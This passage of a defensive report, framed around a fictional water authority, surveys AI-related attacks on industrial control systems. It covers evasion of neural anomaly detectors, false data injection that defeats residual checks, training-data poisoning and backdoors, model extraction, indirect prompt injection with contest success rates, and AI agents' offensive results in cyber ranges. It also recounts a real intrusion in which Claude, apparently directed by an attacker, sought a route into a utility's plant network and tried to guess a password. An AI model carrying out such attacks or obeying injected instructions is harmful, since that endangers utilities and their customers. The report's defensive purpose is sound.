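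In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small liquid-mixing plant they built from commercial industrial equipment. Their attacking AI learned by trial and error and was rewarded for wearing out equipment or spoiling the mixture without being detected. One part of it chose when to interfere and another chose how. The researchers measured recall, the share of attacks a detector catches, for detectors using five kinds of neural network. The black-box attack reduced recall by 17–28%, the grey-box attack by 29–69%, and the white-box attack by as much as 99.95%.

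The attacker in these tests was already inside the plant and had taken over a controller, a unit that relays signals to the machinery, or the link between them. Someone in that position could do damage anyway, but evasion would let them continue for longer before anyone noticed. According to Pasikhani and colleagues, the method suits slow processes such as blending and dosing, where small delays look like normal variation. Chlorine dosing at Tarn Valley is one such process. The tests covered only neural detectors, so they don't show how well the attack would work against checks that use physical rules.

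To hide an attack from a detector, an attacker may need to alter only some of the sensors it monitors. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites an experiment on SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant for security research. The experimenters hid real attacks from a neural detector by altering an average of 2.87 of its 12 sensors.

One of the most promising defences is adversarial training, in which developers generate evasion attempts, label them correctly and add them to the training data. This takes extra computing time and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Vassilev and colleagues warn that published defences have often failed later against stronger attacks. One team got past 13 such defences by adapting its attack to each. Tarn Valley should therefore also check important readings against a source that the attacker can't reach.

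### False data injection

Physical checks can also fail if the attacker understands them. In 2009, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed how this could happen in a power grid. Grid operators can't measure everything directly, so they estimate the state of the network from many meters. The readings follow the equation

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the true state, H describes how the state determines each reading, and e is measurement error. The operator's software finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, then checks the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those x̂ would produce without error. A large residual suggests a faulty or manipulated meter.

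Suppose the attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings and chooses them so that a = Hc. These are exactly the changes the meters would show if the true state had shifted by c. The best estimate therefore becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual is the same as before, so the check can't detect the change.

For example, two meters on the same Tarn Valley pipe read 10.1 and 9.9, so the best estimate of the flow is 10.0. Each reading is 0.1 from that estimate, so the squared residual is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The table shows what happens when an attacker adds 2 to one reading, to both readings, and to both when the pipe has a third meter that the attacker can't alter.

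| Situation | Readings | Estimated flow | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.1, 9.9 | 10.0 | 0.02 |
| Attacker adds 2 to one meter | 12.1, 9.9 | 11.0 | 2.42 |
| Attacker adds 2 to both meters | 12.1, 11.9 | 12.0 | 0.02 |
| Same attack, with a protected third meter | 12.1, 11.9, 10.0 | 11.3 | 2.69 |

A third meter exposes the change if it is protected and sends its reading by a separate route. An attacker who controls a shared connection could alter all three readings. Across a whole network, one protected meter reveals a false state only if that state would change the meter's reading if it were real. The operator therefore needs enough protected meters to cover every possible false state.

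The attack also requires a lot of access, because the attacker has to know H fairly accurately and alter every reading that the false state would affect. An AI model that uses the same readings has the same weakness. If both meters on a pump report false but consistent values, the fault predictor receives plausible data that doesn't match the pump's real condition.

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 anomaly detectors on tampered recordings from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium and from a simulated chemical plant. He set the detectors to allow about three false alarms a day. One form of tampering changed the readings of related sensors together so that the physical relations between them still held. At the real facility, the best classical statistical detector flagged practically all of the tampered readings, while the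 better of two neural detectors flagged 2%.

The classical detector's success shows the value of combining different checks. A residual check tests whether the readings agree with one another, whereas some statistical detectors also compare them with the plant's history. Two meters may agree on a flow of 12.0, but a historical check could still raise an alarm if the pipe has never carried that much at three in the morning. One classical detector in the test measured only how quickly readings changed, and it did no better than chance against this tampering because a constant shift leaves the differences between successive readings unchanged.

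None of the detectors caught a replay attack, in which the attacker substitutes earlier, normal readings for current ones. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an experiment in which replay worked poorly unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the monitored signals, presumably because the replayed readings were inconsistent with the live ones. Blakely's facility was in a steady state almost all the time, which may explain why old readings fitted in with current ones.

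Stuxnet, a sabotage program discovered in 2010, replayed recorded normal readings to operators while it damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Blakely, by contrast, created his attacks by altering recorded data, and he did not adapt them to each detector as a determined attacker might. His percentages are of individual readings, so even a detector that flags 2% of them might still raise an alarm during a long attack.

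### Data poisoning

Data poisoning targets a model during training. Tarn Valley's anomaly detector learns what is normal from the plant's historian, the database that stores past sensor readings. If those records include an attack labeled "normal", the detector may learn to ignore similar attacks.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured this effect with data from SWaT. They trained 11 detectors on normal operation, then trained them again after adding attack records as if they were normal. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall:

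F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. The best detector on clean data, a neural network that examines sequences of readings, scored 0.88. Adding one attack record to the training data for every hundred normal ones reduced its score to 0.44. Three detectors that compare each reading with its neighbours in the training data fell from between 0.85 and 0.88 to 0.40 or less. A few attack records can be enough to make similar attacks look normal to these detectors.

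The scores of four simpler detectors fell by no more than 0.07 in any test. One of them, principal component analysis (PCA), summarises how sensor readings usually relate to each other and flags those that don't fit. It scored 0.81 on clean data and about 0.77 in its worst test.

At Tarn Valley, PCA, the simpler detector, would score about 0.07 lower than the neural network if the training data is clean, but about 0.33 higher if the data is poisoned. By this rough calculation, PCA has the higher expected score if the chance of poisoning is above about 17%. The exact figure depends on the dataset, and Ozbek and colleagues scored the neural network on short periods rather than single readings. Still, the neural network's small advantage on clean data is a weak reason to choose it, because poisoning can easily ruin its performance.

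The attacker in the experiment had grey-box knowledge of the data and the training method, and could add records equal to at most 10% of the clean training set. An attacker inside the historian might have that access, but the same harm can come from a mistake. If a technician enters the wrong dates for an attack, some of the data recorded during it ends up in the archive as "normal". Random noise in the stored readings did little damage at the level tested.

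Attackers can similarly corrupt the data that forecasting models learn from. *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates an attacker who raises some of the past demand figures used to forecast electricity demand. If the attacker raises a random tenth of them by 30%, average recorded demand rises by about 3%, and a company relying on the forecast may pay for power that nobody uses.

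A *backdoor* is a more selective form of poisoning. The model behaves normally until its input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker. The attacker usually needs access both during training, to plant the pattern, and later, to insert it into the model's input. *Mind the Intention* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a forecasting model produce errors chosen to disrupt electricity distribution. Ordinary accuracy tests may miss the backdoor because the forecasts look right when the pattern is absent.

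These industrial results come from research, but people have poisoned a publicly available system. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its 2016 launch, after users taught it to post offensive messages.

The best defence is to control who can add or change training records, and to store a trusted set of examples separately. Tarn Valley should test every retrained model on that set before it replaces the old one. In Ozbek and colleagues' experiment, adjusting the alarm thresholds on clean data did not fix the worst detectors, but testing them on clean data would have revealed the problem before anyone relied on them.

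### Theft of a model or its training data

An attacker can learn a lot about a model by asking it questions. In *model extraction*, the attacker uses the answers to build a copy. Suppose Tarn Valley offers an online forecast of daily water demand that depends only on temperature T and rainfall R:

demand = a + bT + cR

The service predicts 60 million litres for a dry day at 0°C, 65 million for a dry day at 10°C, and 58 million for a day at 0°C with 10 millimetres of rain. The first answer gives a = 60. Comparing it with the others gives b = 0.5 and c = −0.2, so the attacker has recovered the whole model with three questions. A large neural network has far too many internal values for this method, but an attacker can collect many answers and train a substitute on them that behaves in much the same way.

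Copying a model saves the thief the cost of developing it and lets them practise evasion in private, with white-box knowledge of the copy. Researchers trained a copy of the model behind Proofpoint's commercial email filter and used what they learned to get messages past the real one. In industry, *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* points out that attackers could query demand-forecasting services in the cloud without breaking into anyone's network. This is a plausible way to copy a model, but not a documented theft.

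Other attacks extract information about the training data. In *membership inference*, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in that data. If Tarn Valley trained a model only on households that had applied for its low-income benefit, an attacker who confirmed that a neighbour's record was in the data would learn that the neighbour had applied. *Reconstruction* recovers some of the data itself. Encryption during training doesn't prevent either attack, because the information leaks through the finished model's answers.

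The simplest protection is to leave personal records out of the training data unless the model needs them. Operators can also require users to log in, limit how many questions each may ask, and return answers without detailed confidence scores. If a model must learn from sensitive records, developers can use *differential privacy*, which adds a measured amount of noise so that no single record has much influence on the model. Too much noise makes the model less useful, and limits on questions are less effective against someone with many accounts.

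### Prompt injection

Prompt injection affects models that read text and follow instructions, such as Tarn Valley's website assistant. In direct injection, a user types a hostile instruction. In indirect injection, someone hides the instruction in an email, document or web page that the model will read on another person's behalf.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C explains why prompt injection is difficult to prevent. He is a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which published the article in December 2025. His example is a recruitment tool that uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so.

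Databases used to have a similar problem. An attacker could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by marking which part of a request was a command and which was data, a distinction that the database enforces. A language model receives the employer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), with no enforced boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the CV as data and train the model to respect the label, but the label is more text for the model to interpret. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

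The largest measurements come from contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the model take a harmful action and hide it from the user. In one scenario, a hidden instruction told an email assistant to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Overall, 8,648 attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

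The contestants had more help than most real attackers. They could see the conversation so far, knew exactly which action to trigger, and could retry after a failure. The researchers therefore treat the results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. They did not test longer attacks, in which an attacker adapts to the model's replies.

Newer models are harder to fool. Anthropic found that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder reports. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models have saturated commonly used robustness tests, so those tests can no longer measure improvement. But *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of complex office tasks from the security firm PromptArmor, still records successful attacks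 on leading models from every provider.

Results also depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that in tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. The slower rise suggests that some situations were easy to exploit, while others were hard to exploit even with repeated attempts. Tarn Valley can't rely on an average from someone else's tests, because its own assistant may work in a situation that is easy to exploit.

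Criminals have started using prompt injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails intended to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Finding such an email doesn't show that any assistant followed its instructions. Two months earlier, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for attacking AI agents this way. The attacker needs little access, since anyone can send Tarn Valley an email.

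The best defence is to limit what the model can do after it has read something hostile. The FBI's December warning includes a firm rule for internal AI tools that read untrusted outside material, such as emails, suppliers' invoices and customers' requests. The design of the system must prevent these tools from making payments, altering records or changing settings without human approval. The block has to be in ordinary software outside the model, because a hidden instruction might override a written instruction telling the model to ask first.

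At Tarn Valley, an AI tool might read the billing contractor's invoices and prepare payments. An attacker could send an invoice with hidden text that gives a new bank account. Under the FBI's rule, the tool can draft the payment, but the payment system won't release it until a staff member approves it.

Approval works only if that person sees the real action. The contest showed that a manipulated model can describe a harmful action as harmless, so the approval screen should take the amount and account number directly from the payment system. The clerk should then check any new account by calling the contractor on a number already on file. Too many approval requests would also weaken the defence, since people who approve a hundred routine payments a day may stop reading the requests.

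David C recommends the related principle that a model reading material from someone should have no more power than that person. While the website assistant handles a customer's message, it could look up that customer's bill but not anyone else's. Filters that search for suspicious phrases can help a little, but attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. Logging the model's failed actions may be more useful, because an attacker often needs several attempts.

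### Tampering with the supply chain

Tarn Valley's website assistant uses a model from one company, software from several others and documents from the authority's own suppliers. Thapa and colleagues define the AI supply chain as everything needed to build and run an AI system, including training data, model files, software libraries, cloud services and updates. An attacker who alters any of these can compromise the system before the authority switches it on.

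The main dangers are in the model file and the software around it. A supplier's model may contain a backdoor, which can survive further training by the customer. Some file formats can also carry program code that runs when someone loads the model, so a malicious file gives the attacker access to the computer itself. The software that connects a model to databases and tools is another target because it often holds passwords for all of them.

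The attacker needs access to a supplier or a public download site, but not to the victim. One successful attack can reach many organisations, as happened with conventional software in the attack on ConnectWise's customers. This is a particular concern for large language models shared across an industry. If twenty water companies use the same tampered model to explain alarms, all twenty may receive the same bad advice on the same day, and comparing that advice won't reveal the mistake.

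There is some evidence of such attacks outside laboratories. OECD's *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems* says that the security company CrowdStrike found attackers poisoning AI frameworks, the software that developers use to build AI systems. The page is a brief AI-generated summary without named victims or technical details, so it is only weak evidence of how common the problem is.

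The most useful defence is a complete list of the models, datasets and software in each system, with their sources and versions. When a supplier announces that someone has tampered with a component, Tarn Valley can then find out within minutes whether it is affected. The authority should also accept only files with a valid digital signature, which shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. A file could still have been tampered with before the publisher signed it, so the authority should try each new version on an isolated machine without real passwords, and keep the previous version ready in case it has to switch back.

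## Can AI attack the control systems of plants and utilities?

Fooling Tarn Valley's fault predictor does damage only if someone relies on the bad prediction. An attacker who gets into the operational technology (OT) can stop the pump directly. In May 2026, an AI model completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. There is one well-documented real-world case of AI helping an intruder try to enter a utility's OT, and that attempt failed.

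### How OT differs from office IT

Much OT is old, and its designers assumed that no outsider would reach the network. Many plants still use Modbus, a protocol (a set of rules for exchanging messages) from 1979. The original version gives a controller no way to check who sent a command. If Tarn Valley's controllers use it, they will carry out commands from anyone who reaches their network, which makes them easier to attack than a modern email system.

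The attacker still has to know which command to send. A typical Modbus command tells a controller to store a number in a numbered slot. The message doesn't show whether slot 12 holds a pump speed, a tank level or the chlorine dose. The engineers who set up the plant chose the numbering, so two plants with identical controllers may use the slots differently.

Updates are also harder to install. Office staff can restart a laptop overnight, but a treatment plant runs day and night. An update could change how a controller behaves, so engineers test it first. They then wait for a planned shutdown to install it, which can leave known flaws unfixed for months or years.

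Automatic blocking is also riskier in a plant than in an office, because wrongly cutting off a controller may stop the plant, while wrongly locking a clerk's account only loses the clerk an hour. Thapa and colleagues list this low tolerance for false alarms as one of the constraints operators face.

Most plants with dangerous processes also have safety systems, which are separate controllers that shut equipment down when a pressure or temperature leaves its permitted range. Some protections are purely mechanical, such as a relief valve that opens under pressure whatever the software does. An attacker who wants to damage equipment has to get around these protections. Interrupting production is easier, because a working safety system will itself stop the plant.

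Finally, the attacker needs to understand the physical process, which has its own pace. Suppose that 30 million litres of water a day flow through a 10-million-litre tank at one of Tarn Valley's works, and that the chlorine dosing stops. If the water in the tank is well mixed, the concentration after *t* hours is

c(t) = c₀ × e^(−t/τ)

Here c₀ is the starting concentration and τ is the tank's volume divided by the flow, which comes to 8 hours. Chlorine would take 8 × ln 5, or about 13 hours, to fall from 1.0 to 0.2 milligrams per litre. The real time would be shorter because chlorine also reacts with substances in the water, but staff would still have hours to notice the change, for example by testing a sample by hand. An attacker who uses AI to find a password faster can't make the tank empty any sooner. Operators of an electricity grid have much less time, because a circuit breaker opens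 in a fraction of a second.

### Which skills carry over

Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, surveyed 226 sources to examine how AI gives attackers and defenders new abilities, how tampering enters through data and suppliers, how failures spread between systems, who stays in control, and whether organisations can respond. They found 157 sources relevant to attackers' and defenders' new abilities but only 23 on how failures spread between systems.

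The skills that carry over best from IT are those an attacker needs before touching any equipment: researching the target, writing deceptive messages, adapting malicious software and doing some of the work to exploit a flaw. Some techniques may also transfer to industrial protocols. But an effective OT attack still depends on knowing the protocol, the process, the safety limits and how engineers set up that particular site. Thapa and colleagues conclude that AI lowers these barriers without removing them. They found the strongest evidence for attacks in which AI assists a person or works with partial independence. Their search ended in January 2026, so it missed advances made later that year.

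The need for site knowledge may be a weaker barrier than it seems, because operators often keep manuals, network diagrams and lists of controller settings on office computers. If Tarn Valley does this, an intruder who steals the files could have a language model search them for the meaning of slot 12. The documents might be out of date, but the intruder would no longer need to have worked at the plant.

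*CritBench* (2026) tested whether language models can use such knowledge. Its 81 tasks concern digital substations, which use networked devices to switch power and change its voltage. The models reliably read files describing a substation's layout and handled single-step tasks with recorded network traffic. They did worse with live systems, where they had to track changing conditions and send several correctly formatted messages in a row. A model's ability to understand a substation diagram is therefore weak evidence that it could operate the substation. The researchers plan to add real hardware because devices from different manufacturers behave differently.

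*Dragos OT CTF 2025*, a paper by Alias Robotics, reports that the company's AI agent solved 32 of 34 challenges and finished sixth, with 18,900 points, in a 2025 contest run by Dragos, an industrial security company. The contest was a capture the flag event, in which contestants solve security challenges and collect a hidden piece of text as proof of each solution. The challenges included analysing industrial network traffic and the software inside controllers.

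The agent was fastest at the start, reaching 10,000 points in 5.4 hours. It averaged 1,846 points an hour, compared with 1,347 for the five best human teams on their way to the same score. It briefly held first place between the seventh and eighth hours. The company stopped it after 24 hours, while the contest was still running. The three leading human teams each solved 33 challenges, including the hardest, a 1,000-point challenge that nobody else solved.

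Alias Robotics sells AI security tools and published these results itself. It calls the agent "fully automated" in one place but describes "minimal" human intervention in another. The ranking still suggests that the agent had broad knowledge of OT. But the designers had planned a solution to each puzzle, and a wrong answer could not cause physical damage or alert an operator.

### Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a cyber range called Cooling Tower to measure whether a model can link the steps of an attack, which separate puzzles don't show. The range imitates the control system of a power plant. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the exercise as a seven-step attack. The model starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders, and isn't penalized for triggering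 alarms.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the range when AISI tested it in April 2026. The model got stuck in the IT sections, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The failure therefore revealed little about its skill with OT. In the same round of tests, the model completed AISI's other range, a 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts.

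In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also completed the company network in 6 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. If each attempt had the same chance of success, the Cooling Tower result would be consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. But even one success there shows that the model could get through both the IT and the OT sections.

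The change took about a month and required only a later version of the same model. If a utility bases its security plans on what models cannot do, those plans may be out of date before it carries them out.

Models have since become much better at attacking office networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, took over a better-protected network in every completed run. The test range imitates a company network, so the result doesn't measure skill with OT. It is still relevant to plants, because Mythos Preview couldn't get past the IT systems in April. At Tarn Valley, too, an intruder would probably have to get through the office network before reaching the chlorine controls.

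### A working model of a water plant

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy lab, has used Claude to attack a simulated water treatment plant. Much of the simulation is a physical scale model that PNNL built with working pumps, valves, tanks, sensors and industrial controllers. Air bubbles stand in for the ozone that treats water in a real plant, and small lights stand in for ultraviolet disinfection. An attack on the model can make a tank overflow, spoil the treatment mixture or leave operators unable to tell what is happening.

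PNNL built an agent called ALOHA to speed up adversary emulation, in which defenders recreate a known attack to see whether they could stop it. Defenders usually have to rebuild the attack themselves from a written description. ALOHA uses Claude to turn that description into a sequence of actions, then runs them against an isolated copy of the target. The defenders make changes and run the attack again.

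PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that ALOHA needed three hours for an attack of more than 100 steps, a job that would normally take weeks. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* makes clear that this comparison is based on an estimate, since no human team was timed rebuilding the same attack. The two accounts also differ on what the three hours covered. Anthropic says ALOHA reconstructed the attack in that time, while PNNL says it defended against it, which would presumably include repairs and further tests.

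Both accounts emphasise how well Claude dealt with problems, and neither reports a mistake by it. During one run, a tool the researchers had built to bypass a Windows security feature failed, and Claude found another known way to bypass it. Loc Truong, who leads the project, told SIGNAL Media that a broken network connection had prevented the agent from downloading a file it needed. The agent kept trying and reached its objective without the file, using a method the researchers had not planned.

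This ability is useful for finding weaknesses but can be a problem when the aim is to recreate a particular attack. If Tarn Valley wants to know whether its alarms would detect a certain criminal gang, and the agent replaces the gang's method with a better one, the test won't show whether the alarms would detect the gang. Truong's colleague Kristopher Willis gave SIGNAL Media an example involving Conti, a ransomware group whose instruction manual leaked online. Willis said that ALOHA could work through the manual in about an hour, compared with 20 to 30 days for a person. But the English translation of the manual contained incorrect commands, and an agent that quietly corrected them would remove errors that defenders could use to recognise the group.

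The experiment provides less evidence about whether AI can attack OT on its own than its setting suggests. The researchers gave Claude a description of the attack, so it did not have to work out how to harm a water plant. The only step the accounts describe in detail took place on a Windows computer, not on a controller. Claude Sonnet 4, the model they used in summer 2025, is also far behind current models. The test does show that a utility with access to a realistic plant could rehearse many more attacks than before.

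### Making attack data for detectors

Plants have few recordings of attacks, so engineers usually have to create their own to train or test a detector. With a digital twin, they can run the simulated plant normally, then restart from the same point and introduce a false reading or command. The twin calculates how the rest of the plant would respond. Because the engineers know when the interference began, they can label every reading as normal or attacked. They can repeat this at different levels of demand and with larger or smaller changes, without risk to real equipment.

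Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, used a simpler method. They took 30 days of recordings from 214 sensors and control settings at the Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop (METL) at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. METL circulates molten sodium at up to about 650°C, as some advanced reactors would, but contains no radioactive material. The researchers then altered copies of the recordings to imitate attacks, without disturbing the facility.

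Researchers tested 15 attack scenarios at five levels of severity, from 1% to 100% of a chosen maximum. For example, one kind of change added a constant error of 2 units to a reading at full strength and 0.02 units at the lowest level. They ran four detectors on every combination, for a total of 300 experiments. They had trained the detectors only on normal data and used the simulated attacks to test them.

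The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked reading a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The best detector, which looks for abrupt statistical changes, averaged 0.785. A neural network that learns sequences of readings averaged 0.636, a detector that checks the relations between sensors averaged 0.621, and a neural network that tries to reconstruct the readings averaged 0.580. The kind of attack mattered at least as much:

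| Simulated attack | AUC |
|---|---|
| Readings that contradict the laws of physics | 0.903 |
| Short temperature spikes | 0.812 |
| Coordinated changes at several virtual sites | 0.739 |
| False sequences of valve movements | 0.678 |
| Earlier readings replayed as current ones | 0.643 |
| Readings transplanted from another facility | 0.611 |
| Gradual loss of precision with added noise | 0.592 |

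Gradual loss of precision, which looks like an ageing sensor, was the hardest change for the detectors to catch. Transplanted readings were nearly as hard to detect because they came from real equipment and were still consistent with one another. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would prefer changes like these to a sudden spike.

In two scenarios, the detectors tended to do worse as the attacks became more severe. The timing of the data may partly explain this. METL normally recorded one reading a minute, and the researchers converted the recordings to 30-second intervals. Their mildest delay, 0.3 seconds, would barely show in such data. The paper's exact figures also need some caution, because it gives inconsistent numbers of scenarios and describes coordinated attacks as the easiest to detect in its summary, although other attacks have higher scores in its table.

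A detector with a good AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be practical. For the two neural networks, Blakely and colleagues describe an alarm threshold that 15% of the training data exceeded. At one reading every 30 seconds, a similar rate during normal operation would produce about 430 false alarms a day, and operators would soon ignore them. The limit in Blakely's 2026 test was about three a day.

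Altered recordings also don't capture how a plant would respond to an attack. If a false reading shows a tank as full, a real controller may close a valve, which changes pressures elsewhere. A digital twin can calculate those changes, but a recording keeps the values from a day when the valve stayed open. A detector might catch the simulated attack because of this contradiction, then miss a real attack, in which the readings would agree. Tarn Valley should therefore test a detector on a twin or a physical model as well as on altered recordings.

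### Field cases

The best-documented case is the break-in at Monterrey's water utility, one of the attacks in Mexico that Gambit Security investigated. Gambit asked Dragos to help analyse the intrusion, and Dragos examined more than 350 files, mostly malicious programs that AI had written. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* says the attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about it.

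Claude found a server that passed data between the office network and the industrial equipment. Nobody had told it to look for OT, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about such systems. Claude identified the server as a possible route to the utility's operations and marked it as an important target. It read the manufacturer's documentation and noticed that a single password protected the login page. It then ran an automated attempt to guess it, which failed.

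The attacker went back to stealing data. According to SecurityWeek, Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any control system or gained a view of the utility's industrial operations. The case shows that AI can point an attacker towards OT, but not that it can operate the equipment. It is also unclear how the attack would have continued if the password had been weaker.

Claude's main contribution was recognising what the server was for. An ordinary data thief might have ignored it as an unfamiliar machine. Claude identified it within hours of the break-in, and Dragos says this normally takes considerably longer. Attackers' ignorance of OT has probably protected small utilities like Tarn Valley in the past, but they should no longer count on it.

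The public record contains one well-documented attempt to reach OT with AI's help and no confirmed success. Dragos wrote in May 2026 that it had not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt industrial systems. Attackers have since adopted ready-made frameworks such as ARTEX, and the autumn's warnings from CISA and the FBI cover infrastructure operators. However, a break-in at a water company may affect only its email or billing. CISA has not published details of its cases, so it may know of attacks on OT that are not public.

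Dragos recommends strong logins, tight control of the connections between the office and plant networks, and monitoring inside the control network in case an intruder gets through. It sells such monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in recommending it. The Monterrey case supports the advice on logins more directly, because the intruder failed at the login page. At Tarn Valley, the cheapest first step would be to find every server that connects the two networks, remove the connections nobody needs, and require a second proof of identity on the rest.

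## How can planners estimate which attacks will come next?

Tarn Valley can't prepare equally well for every attack described so far, so its planners need to know which ones justify spending money this year. A threat model gives them a starting point but no numbers. To get an estimate, they choose one attacker and one goal, list the steps the attacker has to complete, and judge the chance of success at each. They then judge how far AI would improve those chances or make attempts cheaper. The rest is multiplication:

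expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

When every step is necessary, the chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the chances that each step works, given that the earlier steps worked.

### A worked estimate

Good figures for each step are scarce, because attackers publish little about their failures and victims often keep quiet. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combined industry statistics with expert judgement. One of their models describes a gang of about ten people who rent ransomware from a larger criminal group. The gang enters a medium-sized firm through a flaw in an internet-facing system, copies its data and encrypts the originals. These are the most likely values for a gang that gets no real help from AI:

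| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% |
| Running malicious software | 50% |
| Gaining privileges | 70% |
| Finding the valuable systems | 85% |
| Moving through the network | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% |
| Staying in contact with the malicious software | 90% |
| Copying the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% |
| All nine steps | 6.4% |

No single step looks very difficult, but about 94% of attempts fail at some step. Murray and colleagues estimate a 30% chance that a victim pays, so about 1.9% of attempts would earn a ransom.

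Murray and colleagues' estimate of the number of attempts is much less certain. They assumed that 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware, then narrowed this to about ten gangs by estimating what share had the right size, targets and methods. If each gang makes 200 attempts a year, together they make 2,000 attempts, of which about 128 succeed. But the estimates range from 1 to 40 gangs and from 75 to 500 attempts per gang each year.

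Tarn Valley could borrow the estimated chance of success for each step of an attack and add its own figures. Suppose it faces three attempts a year and a successful attack would cost £2 million. AI then lets the gang try twice as often, and raises its chance of getting in to 70% and of running its software to 60%. The authority responds by separating its networks, which cuts the gang's chance of moving through them to 20%.

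| Situation | Attempts a year | Success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in a year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 6.4% | 18% | £0.38 million |
| Gang uses AI | 6 | 8.9% | 43% | £1.07 million |
| Gang uses AI, networks separated | 6 | 2.8% | 15% | £0.33 million |

With these invented changes, AI nearly triples the expected loss, and separating the networks more than cancels the increase. The comparison would be the same whether an attack cost £1 million or £10 million. But the expected loss is only an average. In most years the authority would lose nothing, and in a bad year it would need to cover a £2 million loss, so it should also consider the chance of a successful attack.

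### What the published models found

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind examine the resources an attack requires. They argue that some stages have been so slow or required so much skill that only well-funded groups could manage them. Finding a zero-day vulnerability, for example, can take an expert months. If AI greatly reduces the time or skill such a stage requires, many more attackers can carry out the whole attack.

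Rodriguez and colleagues began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack. They used breach records and expert interviews to identify the bottlenecks, the stages that required the most time, effort or knowledge from attackers. They then tested an AI model on tasks from those stages. Their aim is to track the cost of attacking the way economists track inflation with a basket of goods.

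In the tests, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges. It did best at avoiding detection, with a 40% success rate, and worst at exploiting software flaws, with 6.25%. It often mistyped commands or fell back on generic strategies. These scores are now out of date, but the method still helps defenders decide where to look. A model can bring in new attackers by removing a bottleneck, but it changes little by making an easy step easier.

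Murray and colleagues also modelled the harm from attacks in nine scenarios, from an amateur sending deceptive invoices to a state stealing secrets. For each scenario, they estimated how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains the general approach, which could also cover biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

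To estimate AI's effect, the researchers asked what attackers could do with a model that had solved security tasks of a given difficulty. Nine experts answered for the ransomware scenario. In a procedure called a Delphi study, they made separate estimates, discussed their reasons and then estimated again. Each expert gave a best guess and a range, and a computer drew thousands of random values from those ranges to show how uncertain the total was.

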